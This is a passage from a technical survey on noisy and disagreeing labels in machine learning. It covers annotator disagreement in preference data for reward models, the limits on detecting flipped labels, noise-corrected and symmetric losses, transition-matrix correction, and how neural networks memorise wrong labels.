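In the video-game example, two annotators may agree that the list is more helpful and the refusal more cautious, but still choose differently because the form asks for one overall winner. Image data has the same problem when one picture is prettier and the other fits the prompt better. Asking about each dimension separately avoids this. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that annotators of MultiPref, one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

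To separate errors from minority opinions, Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if the annotators who gave it later reject all their own reasons for it. This rule avoids counting considered minority opinions as errors, but it also misses labels based on firmly held false beliefs, so questions of fact need an outside check as well.

Researchers define ties in different ways. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) count pairs of equally good or equally bad answers as ties, along with pairs for which the model in training has too little evidence to favour either answer. A pair of the second kind may have a clear winner that the model hasn't learned to recognise. Annotators' behaviour may be a better clue to whether a pair is a tie. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among people who had gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice.

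### Surprising labels and the limit of detection

A surprising label may not be an error. If a thousand people judge a pair with a score gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 270 votes for the lower-scoring answer. But a study that treats the choice of an expert or a gold reward model as the truth would count all 270 as noise. If nobody made a mistake, a developer who adjusts a Bradley–Terry loss for a 27% flip rate overcorrects, because the model already allows for those votes.

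*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves a limit on how well anyone can distinguish a flipped label from an unlikely choice that the annotator really made. The proof assumes that an annotator chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the recorded label is then flipped with probability one half. The analyst knows the true margin d, which is the difference between the answers' scores, but sees only one recorded label.

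The analyst's best rule is to trust the label if it favours the higher-scoring answer and to call it flipped otherwise. This rule is wrong exactly when the annotator actually chose the lower-scoring answer, which happens with probability 1/(1 + exp|d|), where d is the difference between the two scores.

The right-hand column below gives the probability that a label favouring the lower-scoring answer is flipped. It assumes that 20% of all labels are flipped, because assuming 50% would be pessimistic.

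| True margin d | Lowest chance of misjudging a label, at even odds | Chance that a surprising label is flipped, at a 20% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

When two answers' scores differ by a margin of 0.5 and 20% of labels are flipped, most labels that favour the lower-scoring answer still reflect the annotator's real preference. The best policy is therefore to trust every label, even though this misses all the flips. According to the same paper, finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, a margin at which an honest annotator would choose the lower-scoring answer about once in 10,000 times.

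How much repeated labels help depends on what caused the flip. Suppose a software bug reverses every label for a pair. At a margin of 2, taking the majority of three labels lowers the chance of misjudging the pair from 12% to 4%, and taking the majority of five lowers it to 1.4%. At a margin of 0.5, the chance is still 28% with five labels. If one person clicked the wrong button, other people's labels help only by improving the estimate of the margin, which nobody knows in practice, so asking the same person again is more direct.

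### What anonymous votes hide

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate wavering, lasting disagreement and hidden ties, however many votes a developer collects. Three very different situations can all produce an even split:

| Situation | Anonymous forced choices | The same person asked twice | With a tie button |
|---|---|---|---|
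| Everyone wavers | 50:50 | Changes sides half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Two camps hold firm views | 50:50 | Never changes sides | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference | 50:50 | Changes sides half the time | Everybody uses it |

Real data will usually mix these situations. The lasting part of the disagreement is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with their own earlier answers. If these rates are 45% and 20%, lasting differences between people account for 25 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people don't simply repeat an answer they remember. It also counts a stable misunderstanding of the instructions as a lasting difference, so it can't show that a disagreement is about values. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, but they suggest that in practice annotators could label a small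 subset of the pairs again.

Some real ratings clearly don't reflect a lasting view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 25 of the 44 cases, the researchers judged that the content gave no basis for a stable preference. They had picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion doesn't apply to ratings in general.

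### Datasets with several annotators per pair

MultiPref contains 10,461 preference pairs. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowd workers judged each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Its public release left out the pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, which near-ties can't easily explain.

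Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

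Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because they inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators. Most pairs differ in length or format, including those on which someone clicked the wrong button, so such a difference does not show that preference caused the disagreement. If each of four annotators made a random slip on 5% of pairs, about 19% of the pairs on which they really agreed would show a disagreement. Slips could therefore explain a fair part of the 39%, though probably not the pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

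A dataset labelled only by an AI annotator can completely hide disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge compare the MultiPref answers, and it chose a winner in 74% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

### What one reward model learns from several groups

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Students say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

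Suppose 80% of students are richer, and including the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 10 points for each of the others. Average satisfaction would rise by 1.2 points. But four out of five labels favour leaving the information out, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the answer without it higher by log 4, or about 1.4. The labels record which answer each student preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. A noise-correction method that treated the poorer students' labels as flips would widen the gap.

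Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to mixed preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can go against the majority. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons and a model that can represent any set of scores. DPO uses the same loss, so the result should also hold for DPO under the same conditions.

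Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one and the long one to a rambling one, while the other 40% like the long answer best and the short one least.

| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the short one to it. Without the rambling answer in the data, the short one would win. The outcome depends on which other answers the developer included. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a classic objection that this kind of scoring can let a bland answer acceptable to most people beat a distinctive one that some love and others hate.

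A majority can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores matches all its choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if preferences follow no particular structure, such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Cycles are probably less common in practice, since people agree about many answers.

Combining labels that follow different criteria can cause a similar problem. In one half of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested all three models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of these pairs, the one trained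 on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined one in 25%. The combined model would have had this weakness even if every label had been correct under the instructions its annotator was given.

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this without telling the model which half of the data a pair came from, then scored each answer by the low end of its range. The best version favoured the harmful answer in only 13% of the pairs, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to find divided pairs. On MultiPref, their model ranked a diverging pair as more divided than an agreed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard reward model and 50% for guessing. It predicted individual preferences as accurately as the standard model, but 62% is too low to separate diverging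 pairs from agreed ones reliably.

### Should training treat disagreement as noise?

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, accept that people have legitimate differences, but argue that these are "functionally equivalent to noise" if an algorithm has to learn a single preference. They assume that a collective preference lies behind the labels, and estimate each annotator's reliability from how often their labels match it. This is reasonable for a developer who can release only one model. However, a person with consistently unusual tastes will look unreliable, and training may even push the model toward the responses that person rejected.

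*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that averaging suppresses minority views and that the losses add up across preferences. If 30% of users are in the minority on each of formality, detail and style, independently, a model that always follows the majority would fully suit only 34% of them.

Defenders of the noise view can reply that a lone dissent is weak evidence of a minority value. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels that criticises majority voting, concedes that when the vote is two to one, one annotator may have misread the post. Personalisation also needs stable preferences, so Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check for them before tailoring a model to anyone. But the same researchers warn against assuming that unstable answers average out, because inconsistency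 can come with a bias. In a second dataset, the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent ones did.

A compromise is to train on the share of votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) multiplies the DPO margin by 2p − 1, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the favoured answer. A three-to-one vote halves the margin, and a two-to-two vote reduces it to zero, so the pair has no effect on training. This avoids picking a winner when annotators are evenly split, but it treats a pair they strongly disagree about the same as one where they have no preference. The paper's experiments used a language model to simulate the vote shares, so they don't show how well the method handles disagreement among real people.

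Whether a dissenting label is wrong depends partly on why the developer asked people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: applying the designers' standards, providing evidence about some matter, and deciding as representatives of the public. If annotators are meant to apply the designers' standards, a label that departs from those standards is an error, even if it is sincere. If they provide evidence on a question of fact, such as how long to boil an egg, both the majority and the minority can be wrong. If they represent the public, a minority's labels are legitimate votes, and the developer may need to give them extra weight when the group is underrepresented among the annotators.

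## What can be learned in principle from wrong labels?

A learner can find the correct rule even when almost half the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random and there is enough data. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved this for two-way classification. It gives the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, every traveller is searched, so the trainee finds out who was smuggling. The trainee has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. If the searches are reliable, the trainee can drop every rule that contradicts an example, and with enough examples the remaining rules are all nearly right. But a search may miss hidden contraband, or someone may have slipped contraband into an innocent traveller's luggage. Then even the correct rule contradicts some examples, and the trainee would drop it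 too.

Angluin and Laird's solution is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers, and uniform noise flips each label with probability ε. The rule disagrees with a label if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

d(1 − ε) + (1 − d)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)d.

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share ε of the labels. If ε is below one half, every other rule disagrees with more. At 20% noise, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of labels, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 26%. At 40% noise, the figures are 40% and 42%. At 50%, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so the data contain no information about which rule is correct.

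The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate of any rule on the list estimates it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the best rule is NP-complete even for rules that just join simple conditions with "and", so no known method is fast in every case. The guarantee depends on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that if an adversary chooses the errors, the learner can't reach an error rate as low as the share of corrupted examples.

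### How much more data noise requires

The same formula covers examples whose correct label is itself uncertain. Let p be the probability of label A without noise. With uniform noise, the probability of seeing A is

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). When the noise rate ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so q is on the same side of one half as p. For example, in a preference pair with a score gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time without noise. Noise of 20% shrinks its lead over 50% from 23 points to 14, so it still wins 64% of the time.

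A smaller lead takes more data to detect. Suppose 60% of clean labels would favour A. The sampling error of a share estimated from n labels is about 0.5/√n, so with 100 labels it is 5 points, half the lead of 10. At 40% noise the lead is only 2 points. To get the sampling error down to half of that, one needs 2,500 labels, or 25 times as many. In general the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε and the sampling error falls with the square root of n, so the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

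| Noise rate | Share of the lead that remains | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

By this measure, 10,000 labels with 40% noise are worth about 400 clean ones, and labels with 30% noise are worth buying only if they cost less than about a sixth as much as clean ones. The factor is a rule of thumb. If clean labels would be nearly unanimous, a few of them are enough, and noise multiplies the number needed by more than this factor. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that data growing at this rate are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, for infinite families of rules with limited complexity.

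### Repairing the loss

Counting disagreements is impractical for most models, so developers minimise a smooth loss instead. This makes wrong labels more harmful, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit and a confident, correct prediction can incur a huge penalty from one bad label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct for this on average. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss of prediction t on label y, and let −y be the opposite label. With uniform noise, their corrected loss is

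ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(t, y) − ε ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it works, take an example whose true label is y. The record has y with probability 1 − ε and −y with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ̃(t, y) + ε ℓ̃(t, −y)
= [(1 − ε)² ℓ(t, y) − ε(1 − ε) ℓ(t, −y) + ε(1 − ε) ℓ(t, −y) − ε² ℓ(t, y)] / (1 − 2ε)
= ℓ(t, y).

The middle terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. Suppose a classifier assigns 90% probability to the true class, so its clean loss is 0.105. At 20% noise, its corrected loss is −0.627 if the label is right and 3.035 if it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals the clean loss.

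The correction is right only on average, and individual corrected losses vary more than uncorrected ones. The main term of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so bringing it back to its original size takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. The corrected logarithmic loss can also be negative, and a model flexible enough to memorise every recorded label can push it down without limit by becoming ever more confident in those labels, including the wrong ones.

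If the two classes have different error rates, a simpler repair is to reweight the labels. Suppose annotators record 40% of dogs as cats but never record a cat as a dog. A picture that is 70% likely to show a dog then has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of the label "dog", so a classifier trained on these labels would label it a cat. Natarajan and colleagues show that reweighting moves the threshold back to a 50% chance that the picture shows a dog. In this example, each recorded dog gets a weight of 0.7 and each recorded cat 0.3, so the picture scores 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.29 for dog and 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.17 for cat. Developers can find the weights by trial and error on held-out data, without knowing the error rates.

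Symmetric losses need no correction for uniform noise. A loss is symmetric if its values on the two possible labels add up to a constant K, whatever the prediction. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved that uniform noise then leaves the best classifier unchanged. Replacing ℓ(t, −y) by K − ℓ(t, y), the average loss under noise is

(1 − ε) ℓ(t, y) + ε [K − ℓ(t, y)] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(t, y) + εK.

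This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same classifier minimises both, and we don't need to know ε to find it. Counting errors is a symmetric loss with K = 1, which fits an earlier result in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011). The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(ty)) with labels of +1 and −1, is a smooth alternative. The logistic loss is not symmetric, since its two values sum to 1.39 at a score of 0 but 5.01 at a score of 5. For more than two classes, *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the mean absolute error is symmetric. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses for preference pairs.

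In practice, symmetric losses can be hard to minimise. The sigmoid loss is nearly flat for predictions that are badly wrong, so training hardly corrects them. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, tested it in a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With clean labels, the network reached 76.0% accuracy using the sigmoid loss and 87.8% using the logarithmic loss. With 20% uniform noise, the figures were 66.6% and 83.7%. The sigmoid loss did worse in both cases despite its guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the best possible classifier, which training did not find.

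### Correcting with a transition matrix

With several classes, the correction uses the transition matrix T, whose rows give the probabilities of the recorded labels for each true class. Patrini and colleagues propose two versions. Backward correction generalises the unbiased loss by multiplying the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T, so that the average over recorded labels again equals the clean loss. Forward correction multiplies the classifier's predicted probabilities by T to predict the recorded label, then compares this prediction with the label the annotator recorded.

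For the invented photo-app matrix from earlier, take a picture of a dog that the classifier rates 90% dog, 8% cat and 2% fish. The predicted chance that the record has "cat" is 0.90 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 0.86 + 0.02 × 0.01, or 23.1%. The losses are:

| Recorded label | Ordinary loss | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (80% of the time) | 0.11 | −0.63 | 0.31 |
| Cat (18%) | 2.53 | 2.93 | 1.47 |
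| Fish (2%) | 3.91 | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Backward correction recovers the clean loss of 0.11 on average but makes the penalty for the wrong label "cat" larger. Forward correction reduces that penalty, because the matrix already allows for dogs labelled as cats. The average forward-corrected loss differs from the clean loss, but minimising it gives the right classifier if the model is flexible enough. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better. They suspect that backward correction suffers from numerical trouble when inverting the matrix, or changes the shape of the loss in a way that makes training harder.

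Both versions need the matrix. To estimate it, Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network to predict the recorded, noisy labels. They then find the picture with the highest predicted probability of the label "dog" and assume that it certainly shows a dog. Later papers call such a picture an anchor point. If the network predicts the labels dog, cat and fish for this picture with probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, those numbers form the "dog" row of the matrix. Patrini and colleagues repeat this for every class, then train again with the correction.

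They tested the method by flipping labels between similar classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Data | Flip rate in the affected classes | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | 60% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 20% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
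| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 60% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, the network still worked even when most labels in a class were wrong. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half, because the matrix supplies the missing information about which class the wrong labels came from. The estimated matrix failed completely on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, probably because of how the labels were flipped. In each class, 60% of the pictures were given the label of the next class in the group. The pictures most likely to be labelled "otter", for example, were therefore of the preceding animal, and the method used one of them as a perfect example of an otter.

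The gain was much smaller on real errors. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though Patrini and colleagues had estimated the matrix from checked labels. Training on just 50,000 clean labels gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the corrected network on them gave 80.4%. Real errors presumably depend on the individual photograph, and a single matrix can't represent that. A developer who can get some clean labels should therefore train on them as well as use them to estimate the noise.

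### Why a convex loss can fail at any noise rate

Most standard losses are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. This makes them easy to minimise for linear models, because training can't get stuck at a point that isn't a minimum. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proved that minimising such a loss can still fail badly when some labels are wrong. The paper studied boosting, which builds a classifier from a weighted vote of simple ones. For each loss in a broad convex class and any uniform noise rate above zero, it constructed a dataset that is easy to learn without noise, but on which the classifier that minimises the loss under noise gets half the examples wrong.

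The dataset has only four examples, all positive, and two of them are identical. Each has two coordinates, and the classifier predicts "positive" if a weighted sum of the coordinates is above zero. A rule that looks only at the first coordinate gets all four right. The table shows what happens with the logistic loss at 20% noise, with the small number in their construction set to 0.05:

| Example | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Score of the best rule under noise |
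|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The best rule under noise gives the first coordinate a weight of about 1.64 and the second about 2.60, so both penalisers get negative scores. A larger weight on the first coordinate would make those scores positive, but it would also raise the score of the large-margin example, which increases the loss on that example's flipped copies. Increasing the weight on the second coordinate is a better way to reduce the loss, because it raises the puller's score a lot and lowers the penalisers' scores only a little. The average loss is 0.615, slightly lower than the 0.628 for the best rule that uses only the first coordinate, but two of the four predictions are now wrong.

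More data can't fix this, because the calculation already uses the exact noise probabilities. Long and Servedio also proved that neither stopping training early nor limiting the size of the weights prevents the failure.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model, though many readers had concluded that convex losses are unsuitable for noisy data. When they boosted richer models, including decision trees, on the same data with convex losses, the models learned the correct rule whatever the noise rate. A decision tree can score each example separately, so it can predict an 80% chance of a positive label for all of them, whereas a linear model has to trade one example off against another. The counterexample is therefore a weaker argument against the logistic loss in large neural networks, which are far from linear.

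Changing the loss while keeping the linear model doesn't necessarily help either. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proposes the unhinged loss, 1 − v, where v is the score multiplied by the label. This loss is convex and symmetric, and Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover it because it can be negative. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a simple dataset on which minimising this loss produces a classifier that gets half the examples wrong, even with clean labels. The loss is still robust in the technical sense, since noise makes the classifier no worse. So a proof that a loss tolerates noise is of little use unless the loss also works on clean data.

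### Errors that depend on the example

Suppose the noise rate varies from one example to the next but stays below one half everywhere, and that for any given example, each label is equally likely to flip. Then the formula for q holds for each example separately, and the most common label is still the right one, so a flexible model with unlimited data would find the correct rule. But the noisiest examples need the most data, and in preference training the noisiest examples are often the close comparisons.

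A model that can't fit every example will also make different compromises with noisy labels than with clean ones. With a symmetric loss, an example with noise rate ε counts in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so easy cases with 5% noise have a weight of 0.9 and hard cases with 40% noise have a weight of 0.2. If the model can't fit both, noise makes it more likely to get the hard cases wrong. Ghosh and colleagues show that if the best classifier has an average clean loss of r, the one learned from noisy labels has an average clean loss of at most r/(1 − 2ε_max), where ε_max is the highest noise rate of any example. This limit is 5r when ε_max is 40%.

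If the noise rate exceeds one half for some examples, the correct rule can disagree with more labels than a wrong rule does, even when most labels are right. Angluin and Laird give a minimal example with two types of traveller, a and b, where the correct rule is to stop both. Type a makes up 10% of travellers and has the wrong label 60% of the time, while type b makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that stops only type b disagrees with 47.2%. More data would make the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

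A shared bias, such as favouring longer answers, has the same effect on preference pairs. It can raise the noise rate above 50% on the pairs where the longer answer is worse, even if the rate across the whole dataset is only 10%.

### What the noisy labels alone cannot reveal

The repairs that use a noise rate face another difficulty, because different noise rates can produce exactly the same data. Suppose that the chance of the label "dog" ranges from 20% for the least doglike pictures to 80% for the most doglike. At least three explanations fit:

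| Assumed uniform noise | True chance of a dog, least doglike pictures | True chance of a dog, most doglike pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |

The labels may be clean and the pictures ambiguous, the pictures may be clear and a fifth of the labels wrong, or there may be some of both. Collecting more labels of this kind would not show which is true. The classifier's decisions are the same in all three cases, because uniform noise does not move the point where both classes are equally likely, but its confidence should be very different.

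If the error rates can differ between classes, the decisions also become uncertain. Suppose the chance of being labelled "dog" ranges from 0% to 60% across pictures. If the labels are clean, a picture with a 42% chance of that label is more likely to be a cat. If annotators mislabel 40% of dogs and no cats, the same picture is 70% likely to be a dog.

Assuming that anchor points exist resolves this. If some pictures certainly show dogs and others certainly show cats, only the last row of the table is possible. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the general problem of many matrices fitting the same labels, and uses anchor points to guarantee a unique answer. If a dataset has no anchor points, the standard method still picks the most extreme picture. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021)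 points out that the estimated matrix then stays wrong however much data one collects. In the first row of the table, for instance, the method would estimate 20% noise in clean labels.

*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) replaces this assumption with the assumption that an example and its nearest neighbours belong to the same true class. The labels of several similar pictures then work like several annotators' labels for one picture, and the error rates can be worked out from their pattern of agreement, much as in Dawid and Skene's method. Like that method, it fails when errors are shared, for instance when annotators give a whole cluster of similar pictures the same wrong label.

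The problem is worst when each example may have its own transition matrix. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that these matrices can't be identified from noisy labels without additional assumptions. To learn more about them, a developer needs information beyond the noisy labels, such as a clean subset or a record of who labelled what.

### When ignoring the noise is hard to beat

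*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that under instance-dependent noise, no method can avoid a worst-case error that includes a part proportional to the noise level, and more data doesn't reduce this part. Choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels, without correcting for the noise, comes within a constant factor of this limit.

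*Label Noise* (2024) refines the analysis with a measure called relative signal strength, which compares how much more probable the best class is than the others under the noisy labels and under the clean ones. For uniform noise with two classes, it equals 1 − 2ε, which also determines how much data is needed. If the best class remains the most probable under the noisy labels for every example, the paper calls the problem immune to noise. A learner can then train as if every label were correct and still reach the best classifier with enough data.

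These worst-case results concern a learner that has only the noisy labels, so they do not contradict Patrini and colleagues' experiments, in which forward correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 17.1% to 68.4%. In those experiments the network also received the true matrix, and most labels in every class were wrong, so the problem was not immune. At a flip rate of 20%, where the correct label was still the most common in each class, correction with the true matrix gained only 4.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

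Patrini and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible network should not need correction in theory, but they expect correction to help because real datasets are finite. With limited data, a large network can fit each wrong label individually instead of learning the most common label among similar examples. The guarantees that noise can be ignored don't cover a network that does this.

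## How do neural networks memorise wrong labels, and how does that help to find them?

A large neural network can memorise its training labels even when they have nothing to do with the pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 random labels and trained standard image networks on them. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, learned to reproduce every random label. It classified 9.8% of new pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the whole training set, and it classified 86–89% of new pictures correctly. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

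The researchers had not changed the training settings, and training took only moderately longer than with true labels. This undermined the common explanation that large networks work on new data because their design limits them to simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network with such a limit would have made many errors on the random training labels.

But networks learn some labels before others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy on held-out pictures. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. They also trained a small network for one pass through the data from 100 random starting points. With real labels, the network got some pictures right almost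 every time and others wrong almost every time, whereas with random labels the pictures differed much less in how often the network got them right. Easy pictures presumably share a pattern with many others, and random labels leave few such patterns to learn.

### Why shared patterns come first

During training, each example pushes the network's prediction towards the recorded label. With the logarithmic loss, the push is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to that label. Suppose there are only two classes, and the training set contains 100 similar pictures of dogs, of which 20 have the label "cat":

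| Predicted chance of "dog" | Push from 80 correct labels | Push from 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 × 0.5 = 40 towards "dog" | 20 × 0.5 = 10 towards "cat" |
| 80% | 80 × 0.2 = 16 towards "dog" | 20 × 0.8 = 16 towards "cat" |

At first the correct labels easily outweigh the wrong ones, and the network learns that pictures with these muzzles and ears show dogs. Once it gives "dog" a probability of 80%, the pushes cancel out, so the features that all the dogs share can't reduce the loss any further. But each mislabelled picture now pushes four times as hard as a correctly labelled one, and few other pictures push back on its own details, such as a red gate in the background. The network gradually learns that a dog in front of a red gate is a cat, and then gets new pictures with red gates wrong. This is why test accuracy can rise and then fall.

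The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives much the same explanation: early in training, the pushes from wrong labels conflict and partly cancel, while those from shared patterns add up. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that both phases occur even in a linear classifier, if the classes form tight clusters and there are almost as many input features as examples. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true class of the mislabelled examples, but if training continues for long enough, it reproduces every wrong label. Memorisation therefore requires only enough features to tell individual examples apart, not a deep network.

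### Stopping early, or holding on to early predictions

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak in test accuracy. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing half of the labels with random ones. About 45% of the labels were then wrong, since a random label is sometimes the right one. Test accuracy peaked at 79.4% and ended at 57.9%, so stopping at the peak would have left it more than 21 points higher.

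A developer can look for the peak with held-out examples, whose labels may also be noisy. Angluin and Laird's formula shows that under uniform noise, the most accurate classifier also disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. But if the held-out labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, measured accuracy can keep rising while the network learns those errors.

Early stopping also cuts off learning from difficult but correctly labelled examples. Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularisation, lets training continue but makes it costly for the network to abandon its earlier predictions. For each example, it keeps a running average t of the probabilities that the network has predicted so far. It then adds a term to the usual loss:

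λ log(1 − p·t)

Here p is the current prediction, p·t is the sum over classes of the product of the two probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the term. The term decreases as p agrees more with t.

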